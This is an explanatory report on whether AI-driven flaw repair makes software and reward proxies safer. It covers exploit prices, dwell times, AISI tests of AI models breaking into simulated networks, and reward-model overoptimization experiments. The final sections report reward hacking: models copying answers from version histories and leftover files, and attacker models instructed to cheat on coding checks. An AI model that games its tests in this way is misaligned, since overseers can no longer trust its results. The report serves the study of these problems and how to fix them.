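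Searching the same program again is a more direct test. If the supply is sparse, a second search should find fewer flaws once those from the first have been repaired. The best public example is the Firefox browser. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*, report that the model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, then searched a version two releases later with Mythos Preview, and found and fixed 271 flaws.

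The first search found 22 flaws and the second found 271, so the first found about 8% of the combined total. If most of the 271 were already present during the first search, it left most of the supply in place. But the second search used a stronger model, and the two may have differed in effort. We cannot tell from this comparison how many flaws the second search left.

Researchers could estimate the supply of flaws by running the same model twice, independently, on one unchanged version of a program and comparing the results. If each run found 100 flaws and 50 were the same, the estimate would be about 200 (100 × 100 / 50). If only five were the same, it would be 2,000. These estimates would be low, because both runs would tend to find the easy flaws. They would also cover only flaws that this model can find.

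Anthropic may already have some of the necessary data. In November it lowered several totals after discovering that many of the flaws it had reported were duplicates of its other findings. If the duplicates came from separate scans, their number would help show how close the models are to having found every flaw they can. But Anthropic has not published the overlap between scans, and duplicates can also arise within one scan when the same flaw causes two crashes.

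### A rise followed by a fall

In September 2026, Schneier predicted on his blog, Schneier on Security, that the number of newly found flaws would keep rising as AI improved, then fall as AI ran out of flaws to find. He did not predict how high the number would go or when it would start to fall. According to his post, Microsoft patched about 570 flaws in July, 620 in August and a record 972 in September, so there was no sign of a fall yet.

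The supply model also produces a rise and then a fall in the number of flaws fixed each year. In the earlier example, people fix 60 flaws a year from a supply of 300. If AI doubles the repair rate, they initially fix flaws at a rate of 120 a year. As the supply shrinks toward 150, that rate falls back toward 60, because in the long run people can fix only as many flaws as programmers add. The yearly count would then be the same as before AI, even though the software contained half as many flaws.

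Several things could delay or prevent the fall. Each stronger model may find flaws that earlier ones could not, as happened with Firefox, so the number of flaws that can be found may grow even as people fix them. Slow patching leaves known flaws in the software. Programmers may also add flaws faster. Geer warned in 2014 that machine-written code might change his conclusion, though he could not say in which direction.

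Spring (2023) goes further in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* and argues that any modern software in use always has more undiscovered flaws. According to Empirical Security, the argument connects listing a program's flaws to the halting problem in computer science. No procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. Such limits mean that no general method can certify every program as free of flaws, but the number of flaws can still fall, and the remaining ones can become too hard for most attackers to find. Schneier's prediction needs only such a decline, so it could come true even if no one ever finds the last flaw.

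## What the price of a zero-day exploit reveals

The price of a working exploit might show how much work it takes to turn a flaw into an attack. The number of flaws people find does not show this, and it depends on how hard they look. Brokers now advertise payouts of several million dollars for an exploit that takes over an iPhone, far more than ten years ago. If exploits cost more because they are harder to make, software makers may be outpacing attackers, at least on phones.

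### Who buys exploits and what they get

Governments buy exploits for espionage and police work. Many US agencies have a legitimate use for hacking tools but lack the size or skills to build them, according to Lawfare. Some buy through brokers, who purchase exploits from researchers and sell them on. Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* distinguishes brokers from resellers, who package exploits or spyware with training and technical support. Spyware firms build exploits into a finished product and charge customers for access to a certain number of phones. Software makers also pay for flaws through bug bounties, so they can fix them.

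The most expensive product is usually a chain, a set of exploits that together defeat all of a device's protections. A "zero-click" chain needs no action by the user, while a "one-click" chain needs one, such as opening a link. An exclusive sale costs more because the seller promises not to sell the exploit to anyone else.

Drawing on experience running an exploit research company, d'Antoine (2026) writes in *Introducing the Half-Day* that buyers cannot inspect an exploit before they pay. They often pay in instalments, which according to the NATO Association of Canada reassures them that the seller will not resell the exploit and so cause it to be discovered sooner. *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that if a sale is not exclusive, buyers have a reason to use the exploit quickly, before another customer's attack exposes it.

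### From price to security

The inference under test is that if software hardens faster than attackers improve, a working exploit costs more to produce, so its price rises. If each attempt to build an exploit costs A and succeeds with probability s, then

average cost of a working exploit = A / s.

If each attempt costs $200,000 and half succeed, a working exploit costs $400,000 on average. If new protections cut the success rate to one in five, the average rises to $1 million. Failed attempts and the search for flaws can add more to the cost than writing the exploit, which took a median of 22 days in the group Ablon and Bogart studied.

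We can conclude from an exploit's rising price that software in general is getting safer only if we assume that the price follows the cost of producing the exploit, that advertised prices follow what buyers actually pay, and that the targeted product is typical of other software.

### Advertised prices since 2015

Brokers mostly kept their prices private until 2015, when Zerodium, a company that sold exploits to governments and others, publicly offered $1 million for an attack on iOS 9, the iPhone's operating system. Zerodium (2015) announced that one team had won. The table lists the main public offers since then. The last column gives them in September 2025 dollars, converted using the US consumer price index.

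| Date | Buyer | Target | Maximum offer | In 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | Zerodium | iPhone, through the browser | $1 million | $1.4 million |
| Late 2015 | Zerodium | iPhone | $500,000 | $0.7 million |
| September 2016 | Zerodium | iPhone | $1.5 million | $2.0 million |
| January 2019 | Zerodium | iPhone, zero-click | $2 million | $2.6 million |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | iPhone or Android, zero-click | $3 million | $3.8 million |
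| September 2019 | Zerodium | Android, zero-click | $2.5 million | $3.2 million |
| September 2023 | Operation Zero | iPhone or Android | $20 million | $21 million |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | iPhone | $7 million | $7.3 million |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | Zero-click attack by text message | $9 million | $9.3 million |
| August 2025 | Operation Zero | iPhone or Android | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| October 2025 | Apple's bounty | iPhone, zero-click | $2 million | $2.0 million |

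Crowdfense, a broker in Dubai, provides the best comparison because it was the buyer in both 2019 and 2024. Cyber Defense Magazine's *Vulnerability research hub Crowdfense is willing to pay $3 Million* gives its 2019 maximum as $3 million, and Cybersecurity Help's *Exploit broker offers millions of dollars for iOS, Android zero-day exploits* gives 2024 figures of $7 million and $9 million. After inflation, the top offer rose by a factor of 1.9 if the $7 million figure is the right match for 2019, or 2.4 if the $9 million figure is. That is an increase of 13% to 19% a year.

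*Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a compilation made with the help of AI agents, cites a much higher growth rate of about 44% a year from a 2022 academic study of brokers' published maximum prices. That rate isn't adjusted for inflation, but Crowdfense's unadjusted growth was still only 18% to 24% a year. An average across several brokers and products can rise faster than any one broker's offers if new brokers enter with higher bids.

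Bounties are harder to compare over time. Apple's top reward in 2016 was $200,000, but *Zero day broker firm Zerodium has tripled iOS exploit bounty to $1.5M* (Paganini) shows that it was for flaws in the software that starts the phone, not for a complete remote attack. In October 2025 Apple raised its maximum for a zero-click chain from $1 million to $2 million, and for a one-click chain from $250,000 to $1 million. Apple was choosing which research to encourage, since one-click attacks are unlikely to have suddenly become four times as hard while zero-click attacks became only twice as hard. Bonuses can take the reward to $5 million, though SecurityWeek reports that Apple called this unlikely.

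A reader's comment under MacRumors' *Apple Introduces $2M Bug Bounty for Spyware-Level Exploits* (2025) puts Google's maximum bounty for a zero-click attack on Android at $1.5 million. This is weak evidence, and there is no earlier figure to compare it with.

### Offers and actual sales

A broker pays an advertised maximum only if someone delivers the exploit, but the offer attracts publicity regardless. Operation Zero, which sells to Russian buyers, offered $20 million in 2023 and, according to the compilation, only $2.5 million two years later. Phones cannot have become eight times easier to attack in two years. Zerodium's offer halved and then tripled within about a year. Its founder, quoted in MacRumors' *Zero-Day Acquisition Platform Triples iOS 10 Bug Bounty to $1.5 Million* (2016), attributed the increase both to better security in iOS and Android and to a wish to attract more researchers.

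Reported sales are much lower than the largest offers:

- In 2012, a US government contractor paid $250,000 for an iOS exploit.
- In 2016, the FBI paid $900,000 for a way to unlock an iPhone 5C that it already had.
- Peter Williams, a former manager at the US defense contractor L3Harris, stole eight exploits from the company and received $1.3 million for them from Operation Zero, or about $162,000 each.

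*Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* compares the average price Williams received with Operation Zero's $20 million offer, and calls the ratio of more than 120 to 1 the most important figure in the field. But the offer was for a complete attack on a phone, and Williams may have sold single exploits for other products. He was also selling stolen exploits, which put him in a poor position to bargain.

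The compilation's more useful estimate is that brokers usually pay 30% to 70% of the advertised maximum. At those rates, Crowdfense would pay between $2.1 million and $4.9 million on its $7 million offer. If the discount changed between 2019 and 2024, real prices may have risen much more or less than advertised prices did. There are too few sales of similar exploits to check this.

### Other reasons for prices to rise

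Sellers who want to stay in business must charge at least what an exploit costs to produce, but they can charge much more if the buyer values it enough. In *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market*, Miller (2007) described selling a Linux exploit. According to the compilation, one US agency offered Miller $10,000, and another offered $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux. The second agency eventually paid $50,000 for the same work that the first had offered $10,000 for.

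Larger budgets can therefore raise prices without any change in security. Crowdfense's total budget for buying exploits doubled from $15 million in 2019 to $30 million in 2024, which could account for much of the increase in its top offer. Crowdfense could also have raised its budget because exploits had become more expensive. SecurityWeek reported that Operation Zero attributed its $20 million offer to "high demand on the market".

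Exclusivity also raises the price. In 2024 a seller on a criminal forum asked about $30,000 for an exploit against Fortinet's remote-access software, or $60,000 for exclusive rights. Legal risk can raise it too, because researchers may want more money to deal with a broker under sanctions, as Operation Zero has been since February 2026.

Intermediaries raise the price of an exploit for the final buyer. If three brokers in a row each keep 15% of what they receive, the final buyer pays 1 / 0.85³ ≈ 1.63 times what the researcher gets. Public price lists show what brokers offer researchers, so a government's costs can rise even when the lists stay the same. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), a study of how the United States and China acquire exploits, found that middlemen were driving up costs and that exploits had become harder to produce. The second finding supports part of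 the inference.

One reason exploits are harder to produce is that attackers now need to chain more flaws together. Phone makers isolate apps from each other and from the core of the system, so an attacker who breaks into the messaging app needs at least one more flaw to reach the rest of the phone. This isolation can improve security even if repair has not reduced the number of flaws. Longer chains also break sooner, because losing any one flaw breaks the chain. If each flaw has a 13.5% chance per year of becoming public, the rate implied by RAND's average lifetime, a single flaw has an 86.5% chance of lasting the year. A chain of five has only a 48% chance (0.865⁵), assuming the risks are independent and the attacker has no spare flaws.

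### What cheap AI discovery should do to prices

If AI makes flaws cheaper to find, the cost of an exploit should fall. But AI also helps software makers find the same flaws, which shortens the time an exploit works and makes it less valuable to a buyer. d'Antoine uses the term "half-day" for an exploit that is as useful as any other zero-day but that buyers should expect to stop working soon, because AI models search the software so heavily.

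A price can therefore fall for opposite reasons:

| Change | Likely effect on the price of an exploit | Effect on attackers |
|---|---|---|
| AI lets attackers find flaws more cheaply | Falls | Attacks become easier |
| AI lets makers fix attackers' flaws sooner | Falls, because the exploit works for less time | Attacks become harder |
| Makers add another layer of protection | Rises | Attacks become harder |
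| More governments want exploits | Rises | No direct effect on difficulty |

The second effect could also work in the opposite direction, since faster repair may leave so few usable flaws that the remaining ones sell for more.

The monthly cost of keeping access would be a better measure than the price of one exploit. Suppose an exploit costs $2 million and works for 24 months, so access costs about $83,000 a month. If the price halves but the exploit works for only six months, access costs about $167,000 a month. Long-term spying has then become twice as expensive, though someone looking only at the price would think attacks had become cheaper. A criminal who needs access for one day would still benefit from the lower price. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) likewise defines an exploit's value as what a particular buyer can gain from it, minus the costs of finding, maintaining and eventually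 losing it.

### Bounties under strain in 2026

AI has reduced the work needed for at least some exploits. In May 2026, a three-person team at Calif used Claude Mythos Preview to combine two flaws and take full control of a Mac with Apple's M5 chip. *AI批量轰炸苹果bug赏金计划，审核团队已下线* (程浅, 2026) reports that the work took five days and that the exploit got around a memory protection Apple had spent five years developing. The attack required existing access to the computer, so it is not comparable to a zero-click attack on a phone.

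There seems to be no broker list from 2026 that would show whether phone prices have changed in response. The clearest changes are in bug bounties:

- In April, the open-source company Nextcloud suspended its program.
- In July, GitHub, which hosts software projects, sharply cut its public rewards and set up a separate program for invited researchers.
- In August, Apple limited how many reports each person could submit and introduced a 30-day cooling-off period.
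- By early October, Google had stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its open-source bounty.

d'Antoine describes Apple's change as a pause, but Washenko (2026), in *Apple caps bug bounty program due to deluge of AI submissions*, and other news reports describe a cap. It limits the number of reports and says nothing about the $2 million maximum.

These changes mostly reflect how much work it takes to review reports. According to *Apple begrenzt Bugreports* (Chris, 2026), people can now produce a report in minutes with AI, but Apple still needs a person to check each one. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) attributes Google's decision to invalid AI-generated reports that overwhelmed its reviewers. Some AI reports are useful, though. Apple credited Claude, Codex and other AI tools with finding many of the flaws it patched in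 July, according to *Security Bite* (Waichulis, 2026).

GitHub's cut comes closest to a falling price, and it suggests that ordinary flaws may be losing value. Complete attacks on phones still earn large sums. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own*, reports that participants in that October contest received more than $1.2 million in total. The payments show that researchers can still break into a current phone, but they don't show what a government would pay for the same exploit, because contest organizers advertise prizes in advance to attract entries.

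### What phone prices leave out

Even an accurate price for an iPhone exploit would reveal little about other products. When Crowdfense was offering up to $7 million for one, the Fortinet exploit on the criminal forum cost less than 1% as much, though it was advertised as a way into company networks. Another 2024 listing offered a zero-day in an internet-connected device for about $1,000. EngineerIT's *Half of dark web exploit listings target zero-day vulnerabilities* reports that the security company Kaspersky found an average price of $100,000 for exploits that let an attacker run code remotely. Many such listings are scams, so the true prices are uncertain, but the gap between these prices and Crowdfense's iPhone offer is very large.

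The multimillion-dollar offers also apply only to phones with the latest updates. In November 2026 the security firm Sekoia described a campaign that planted code on websites to attack visitors' iPhones and Android phones. *Russia-Linked Hackers Hit iOS, Android Devices With Exploit Chains via Watering Holes* (Arghire, 2026) links the campaign to a Russian group. Every flaw the attackers used already had a patch, according to *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* (2026), so the price of a new zero-day was irrelevant to the owners of those phones.

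The price of an exploit also doesn't show the cost per victim, because an attacker can use it many times. A leaked 2016 price list from NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, set a $500,000 installation fee, $650,000 for the first ten iPhones or Android phones, and $800,000 for 100 more. That came to $115,000 per phone for a customer who attacked ten phones and about $17,700 per phone for one who attacked 110. In the same year, Zerodium offered $1.5 million for a single iPhone exploit. Bilge and Dumitras found that attackers also vary greatly in how widely they use an exploit. Two exploits with the same price can therefore do very different amounts of harm.

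Exploit prices mainly indicate the cost of attacking the best-defended products when they are fully updated. The increase in Crowdfense's offers is modest evidence that this cost rose between 2019 and 2024. It agrees with DeSombre Bernsen's findings, but it may also reflect a larger budget. Records of patching and break-ins are needed to estimate how exposed a typical user or company is. Similarly, the effort needed to hack a developer's best-guarded reward proxy would reveal little about how easily the other proxies used in the same training could be hacked.

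## The defender's dilemma and the attacker's dilemma

The defender's dilemma is the idea that an attacker needs to exploit only one opening to get into a system, while the defender must close them all. The attacker's dilemma is the idea that an intruder, once inside, must avoid every detector, because the defender needs only one alarm. Both can be true because they apply to different stages of an attack. The worst harm often comes in the later stage, when the attacker moves to other machines, copies data or locks files.

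In the PaperCut campaign, for example, the attacker got into hundreds of organizations, but GreyNoise saw only 12 lose control of their whole network.

### Early statements

Richard Bejtlich, who writes the security blog TaoSecurity, contrasted the two dilemmas in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (2009). The defender's dilemma, which he assumed his readers knew, is that an intruder who exploits one victim can compromise the whole organization. He replied with the "intruder's dilemma", in which the defender can start responding after detecting a single sign of the intruder, and is more likely to notice one as the intruder spreads to more systems.

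Libicki, Ablon and Webb (2015), in *The Defender’s Dilemma*, a RAND report, built both stages into a model. An organization's "external hardness" is its chance of keeping attackers out, and its "internal hardness" is its chance of stopping an intruder from doing serious damage. The attacker tries every computer and device, looking for "one place to penetrate". In the model's starting settings, each computer has a 99.97% chance of resisting and each other device, such as a phone, has a 99.985% chance. For the smallest organizations, with 100 computers and 50 devices, the chance that an attacker gets in is

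1 − 0.9997^100 × 0.99985^50 ≈ 4%.

For the largest organization, with 2,700 computers and 1,350 devices, the figure is 64%. Libicki and colleagues chose these settings for illustration, because the data needed to check such a model do not exist. They also had to limit how fast the number of machines grows with the number of employees, because otherwise the model made either small organizations invulnerable or large ones certain to be compromised.

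### The arithmetic

Suppose an organization has 100 possible openings, and each has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that an attacker can use. The chance of at least one way in is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

Suppose an intruder must then take ten more steps, such as stealing a password or copying files, and the defender has a 20% chance of detecting each one. The chance of passing unseen is

0.8^10 ≈ 11%.

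The attacker therefore has about a 7% chance of both getting in and finishing unseen (0.63 × 0.11).

The defender can lower that figure at either stage. Cutting the chance of a flaw from 1% to 0.1% per opening lowers it to about 1%, while doubling the detection rate to 40% per step lowers it to about 0.4%. In this example, doubling the detection rate helps more than a tenfold reduction in flaws, as long as every alarm leads to a response in time.

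### When failures are not independent

Both calculations assume that each opening and each detector fails independently. In practice, many computers run the same software, so they have the same flaws. If all 100 openings share one piece of software with a 1% chance of a flaw, the chance of a way in is 1%, not 63%. The average number of flawed openings is still one, but they all fail together, so break-ins are rarer and larger.

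Detectors can share a blind spot. Suppose 80% of intruders come in through devices that nobody monitors, and the defender catches everyone else. The average detection rate is still 20% per step, but an intruder now has an 80% chance of getting through every step undetected.

| Assumption | At least one way in | Intruder passes unseen |
|---|---|---|
| All failures independent | 63% | 11% |
| Partly shared: ten groups of ten identical openings; half of intruders unmonitored, the rest detected 40% of the time at each step | 10% | 50% |
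| Fully shared | 1% | 80% |

Shared failures make "at least one" less likely in both columns. This helps the defender at entry, where one flaw lets the attacker in, but hurts the defender afterwards, when one alarm reveals the intruder.

Defenders do have blind spots. Mandiant reports that intruders using BRICKSTORM, malicious software for poorly monitored routers and VPN devices, stayed in networks for nearly 400 days. Many organizations keep activity logs for only 90 days, so when they discover such an intruder, they have no record of how the attack began.

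Attackers can also try again. Even if they learn nothing from failure, they have a 43% chance that at least one of five separate intrusions goes undetected. If they work out what gave them away and halve the detection rate to 10% per step, a single intrusion has a 35% chance of going undetected. They can sometimes learn this without failing first, by buying many of the same security products and testing their methods in private.

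Libicki and colleagues included this kind of learning in their model. Half of the model's security tools lose effectiveness as more organizations adopt them, because attackers develop countermeasures. After ten simulated years, only one of the twelve best tools came from that half, and it had just come onto the market. The tools that lasted, such as better management of how computers are set up, did not depend on distinguishing an attacker's behavior from normal activity.

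In the mailing-list post *C2*, Guido (2014) rejected the defender's dilemma, arguing that attackers cannot pursue every opportunity equally. Guido wanted defenders to create an "attacker's dilemma" by forcing attackers into difficult choices, but this report uses the term differently. In the example, an attacker with time to examine only 10 of the 100 openings has about a 10% chance of finding a way in, though cheap AI agents weaken this protection.

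### What one alarm can achieve

Magonia's *The Defenders Dilemma is a Myth*, written by someone who develops detection methods, argues that people who repeat the defender's dilemma often have never investigated a break-in and misunderstand how a typical attack unfolds. The objection is fair when an attacker still has many steps to take after getting in. But an alarm helps only if three conditions hold.

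**An alarm helps only if someone reads it.** TaoSecurity noted in 2009 that detection also depends on how much of the network the security team can see, which the team often does not control because other departments own the computers.

**The defender needs time to respond.** Suppose the harm comes at the end of the ten steps, and the defender takes as long to respond as the intruder takes to complete four steps. Only an alarm in the first six steps then leaves enough time to respond, so the intruder's chance of success rises from 11% to 26% (0.8^6). If the intruder works twice as fast, only alarms in the first two steps come in time, and the chance rises to 64% even though the detectors are no worse.

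**Defenders can stop an intruder after entry only if the harm requires further steps.** An intruder who finds valuable data on the first server can copy it and leave. The criminals who exploited Oracle's E-Business Suite in 2025 may have needed few further steps, because companies keep business records in that software. A reward hack that produces reward immediately may likewise leave no later steps to detect.

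In TaoSecurity's *Incident Detection Paradigms* (2009), Bejtlich argued that intruders generally cannot hide perfectly forever, but admitted that they are harder to detect if they stay briefly and take little. He considered both constraints good for the defense, because a short visit limits what an intruder can steal. That reasoning is weaker for an attacker who wants to destroy something, which may take very little time.

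### Measured dwell times

Dwell time is the period between an intruder's entry and the discovery of the intrusion. Mandiant and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* give these medians from the break-ins that Mandiant investigated:

| Intrusions | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 11 days | 14 days |
| Discovered by the organization itself | | About 9 days |
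| Reported by someone outside | 11 days | 25 days |
| Espionage | | 122 days |

In half of the 2025 cases, then, the intruder had at least two weeks. Organizations found the first evidence of the intrusion themselves in 52% of cases and heard about it from someone else in the rest. That 52% is up from 43% a year earlier, so their own detection seems to be improving.

The sample is biased in both directions. It leaves out undiscovered intrusions, and including them would raise the median. It probably also leaves out many intrusions that victims stopped within minutes, because those victims have little reason to hire investigators. A short dwell time may mean that the defender noticed quickly, or that the attacker locked the files on the first day and left a ransom note.

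Long dwell times weaken the attacker's dilemma as a description of spying, because a spy who goes unnoticed for four months has avoided many possible alarms. They also show that defenders would often have had time to act if an alarm had sounded.

Criminal attacks can leave defenders much less time. In some, one group breaks in and passes its access to another, which steals data or installs ransomware. The median time from entry to this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, largely because the first group now often installs the second group's software itself instead of selling the access on a forum. But hand-offs occurred in only 9% of the 2025 investigations, and the median does not measure how soon the harm followed.

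Help Net Security describes a case in which the second group began hands-on activity about 70 minutes after the infection, then destroyed the victim's backups and installed ransomware. A defender who reacted to the infection could have used that time to disconnect the computer. Mandiant therefore advises organizations to treat even routine malware alerts as urgent.

The PaperCut attacker took about two hours and twenty minutes to go from running code on the first victim's server to controlling the victim's whole network. A security team on duty all night could respond in that time, but a small company whose only technician has gone home probably could not. The attacker's dilemma still holds where someone is watching and can act within an hour or two, but it is little help to a defender who takes nine days to notice an attacker who finishes on the first day.

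### Google's claim that AI can reverse the dilemma

In February 2024, Google's *Secure, Empower, Advance* (2024) called AI the best opportunity to overturn the defender's dilemma and give defenders a decisive advantage. It made three main arguments:

- AI can examine far more code and network activity than people can, so defenders may find flaws that today only attackers and the best-funded security teams find.
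- AI can respond at machine speed, which leaves intruders less time in a network.
- AI can give expertise to the many small organizations that have none. Every attacker already has some skill, so attackers have less to gain.

In the example, the first argument is that AI could reduce the 1% chance of a flaw, and the other two are that it could help ensure someone is watching who can respond in time. But Google also warned that AI would help developers produce more software, which adds openings. If AI cuts the chance of a flaw to 0.1% per opening but the organization ends up with 1,000 openings instead of 100, the chance that at least one has a flaw is again 63%.

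Google's evidence in 2024 was modest. One of its Gemini models had fixed 15% of the bugs found by a set of testing tools, and its security staff spent 51% less time writing up incidents when they used AI. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, described most of the plan as visionary. It reported that Phil Venables, then head of security at Google Cloud, expected defenders to gain a significant advantage within three to five years, or between 2027 and 2029. Google has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells AI security products. It did acknowledge that success was "by no means assured" and that the result could be another arms race.

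Officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) are less optimistic. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, one of the NCSC's chief technology officers, thinks defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. One likely reason is that mistakes matter more to defenders. If an attacker's agent crashes a server, the attacker can move on to another target, but a defender's agent that wrongly shuts down a hospital system does the damage it was supposed to prevent. CrowdStrike's faulty update showed how much harm an automated defense can do. Defenders therefore have reason to keep people in charge of important decisions, which makes them slower.

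Events in 2026 give some support to both sides. Defenders used AI to find and fix flaws in record numbers. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reported in early November that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, but that the head of the NCSC expected a sharp increase in incidents. Three weeks later the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) adds that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new. The total number of attacks may not have risen, because some attackers may have switched to AI from other tools. But if AI mostly helps attackers exploit familiar weaknesses, finding new flaws first will not protect organizations that haven't fixed the old ones.

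### Network tests without defenders

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can break into simulated company networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models succeeded against its hardest network in every run they completed, without human help. The network had stronger security controls than an earlier one that a model beat in April, and its designers had not planted a way in. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

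These results are evidence about the defender's dilemma, because people had reviewed the network's design for security and the models still found a way through it. But the results provide little evidence about the attacker's dilemma, because no security team was watching. AISI said that in its earlier test networks, models also faced no penalty for actions that would set off alerts. A model that does not have to hide can try many things quickly, whereas a real intruder who did the same might soon lose access.

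The conditions favored the models in other ways too. AISI had switched off the safeguards that restrict the public versions, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, far less than the nine days organizations typically took to discover an intruder themselves in 2025, but long enough for an alert team to step in. AISI could measure how much such a team helps by repeating the test with defenders on duty and counting how often they stop the model before it finishes.

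## What is known directly about repairing reward proxies

Researchers have also studied proxy repair directly, first in theory and more recently by training models on flawed rewards and fixing the flaws. Most experiments date from 2025 and 2026, and several use small models. The experiments cover far fewer cases than the software record, but they don't depend on an analogy between software and reward proxies.

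### When updating an incomplete proxy helps

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about L features of the world but can include only J < L of them in the proxy. An AI system then raises the proxy as far as it can. Because resources are limited, beyond some point the system can raise one feature only by lowering another.

One of their examples is a website's recommendation system. The designer values ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally, so true value is the sum of the four. Limited attention and screen space mean that their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose those two start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, and the system shifts resources evenly from one pair to the other:

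| Stage | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| Gains used up | 7 each | 1 each | 14 | 16 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The loss stops there because pushing diversity below zero would free no more resources. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that when lowering an omitted feature always frees something for the proxy, a system that fully optimizes a fixed incomplete proxy eventually pushes true value below any level u, however low. This requires that at least one omitted feature can fall far enough, and that any sufficiently extreme state of the world is either impossible or bad. Formally, the set of possible states worth at least u must be closed and bounded for every u.

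The person can avoid this by updating the proxy at regular intervals. Each new proxy contains the J features that currently add the most value per unit of resources. In the example, these are revenue and engagement until all four features reach 5, at which point the person should stop. If the system moves at most ε per day and the person updates the proxy every δ days, the system moves at most ε × δ between updates. True value is certain to rise if that distance is short enough for the current proxy to remain a good guide.

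If revenue and engagement each rise by one point a week, the person should step in after four weeks and must do so within six to avoid a net loss. If optimization runs twice as fast, those times fall to two and three weeks.

The guarantee also requires that the person can see every feature, including those left out of the proxy, and judge correctly which matter most. The system must not waste resources or interfere with the updates. If it can waste resources, the only way to rule out a loss is to switch it off immediately. The theorem therefore shows that sufficiently fast repair can work, but it does not cover developers who do not yet know what their proxy omits.

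### Retraining reward models between rounds

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a language model is trained to write answers that the reward model scores highly. As the language model changes, it writes answers unlike the ones people compared, and the reward model becomes less reliable. Iterated RLHF repairs the reward model by collecting comparisons of the new answers and retraining it on them, then trains the language model again.

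Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and treated its scores as true quality. The gold model supplied the comparisons for training proxy reward models, the smallest of which was a hundredth of its size.

With only one round, heavy optimization drove the gold score below zero. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive under similar optimization, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores had narrowed. But most methods improved little after the third round, and none eliminated overoptimization.

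The best results came from keeping all earlier comparisons and restarting the language model from its original state each round. When the researchers instead continued training the previous round's model, it overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four, even though the reward model had new data.

Repairing a real reward proxy may be harder than this experiment suggests, because the gold model was right by definition. Human judges would rate an answer that fools them highly in the new comparisons too.

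Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, made corrections during training instead of between rounds. Every five training steps, a separate language model read 32 recent answers and could add one penalty for a pattern that the reward model seemed to favor. They tested this on counseling replies and short stories, using outside benchmarks to estimate true quality:

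| Benchmark score | Best during training | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Counseling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counseling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories, reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, the share of counseling replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and almost every story came to contain the word "galactic". The penalties reduced the decline but did not eliminate it. In counseling, the method found 20 patterns over the run. Some rare ones disappeared within a few steps, while the most common persisted at low rates. Retraining the reward model on the discovered patterns did not prevent hacking either.

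A repaired reward may also work only for a limited amount of training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested repaired rewards by training systems on them from scratch. In simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic, these systems performed almost as well as possible. But in glucose monitoring, performance worsened when training ran much longer than it had during the repair.

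### Closing exploits in coding environments

A coding agent's training environment includes the files it can use and the program that checks its work, and either can contain flaws. *Maco-RL* (2026) found in early experiments that models were copying answers from version histories, leftover build files and duplicate source folders, and removed them. *MiMo-V2.6* alternated between attacking its environments and cleaning them up until an agent searching for exploits could not find a working one in any of them.

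That is a useful stopping point only if the model in training is no better at finding exploits than the hack agent. Two studies tested whether repairs made with weaker models hold against stronger ones. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) used three AI agents: a hacker that looks for an exploit, a fixer that changes the checking program to block it, and a solver that confirms an honest solution still passes. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) first moved the checking program to a separate environment that the agent could not edit, then ran up to 15 rounds of attack and repair.

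The table shows how often stronger models succeeded when the researchers told them to cheat. KernelBench tasks require writing fast programs for graphics chips, and Terminal Bench contains varied command-line tasks.

| Study | Test | Attacker | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | KernelBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0% |
| Zhong and colleagues | KernelBench | Claude Opus 4.7 | 61% | 0% |
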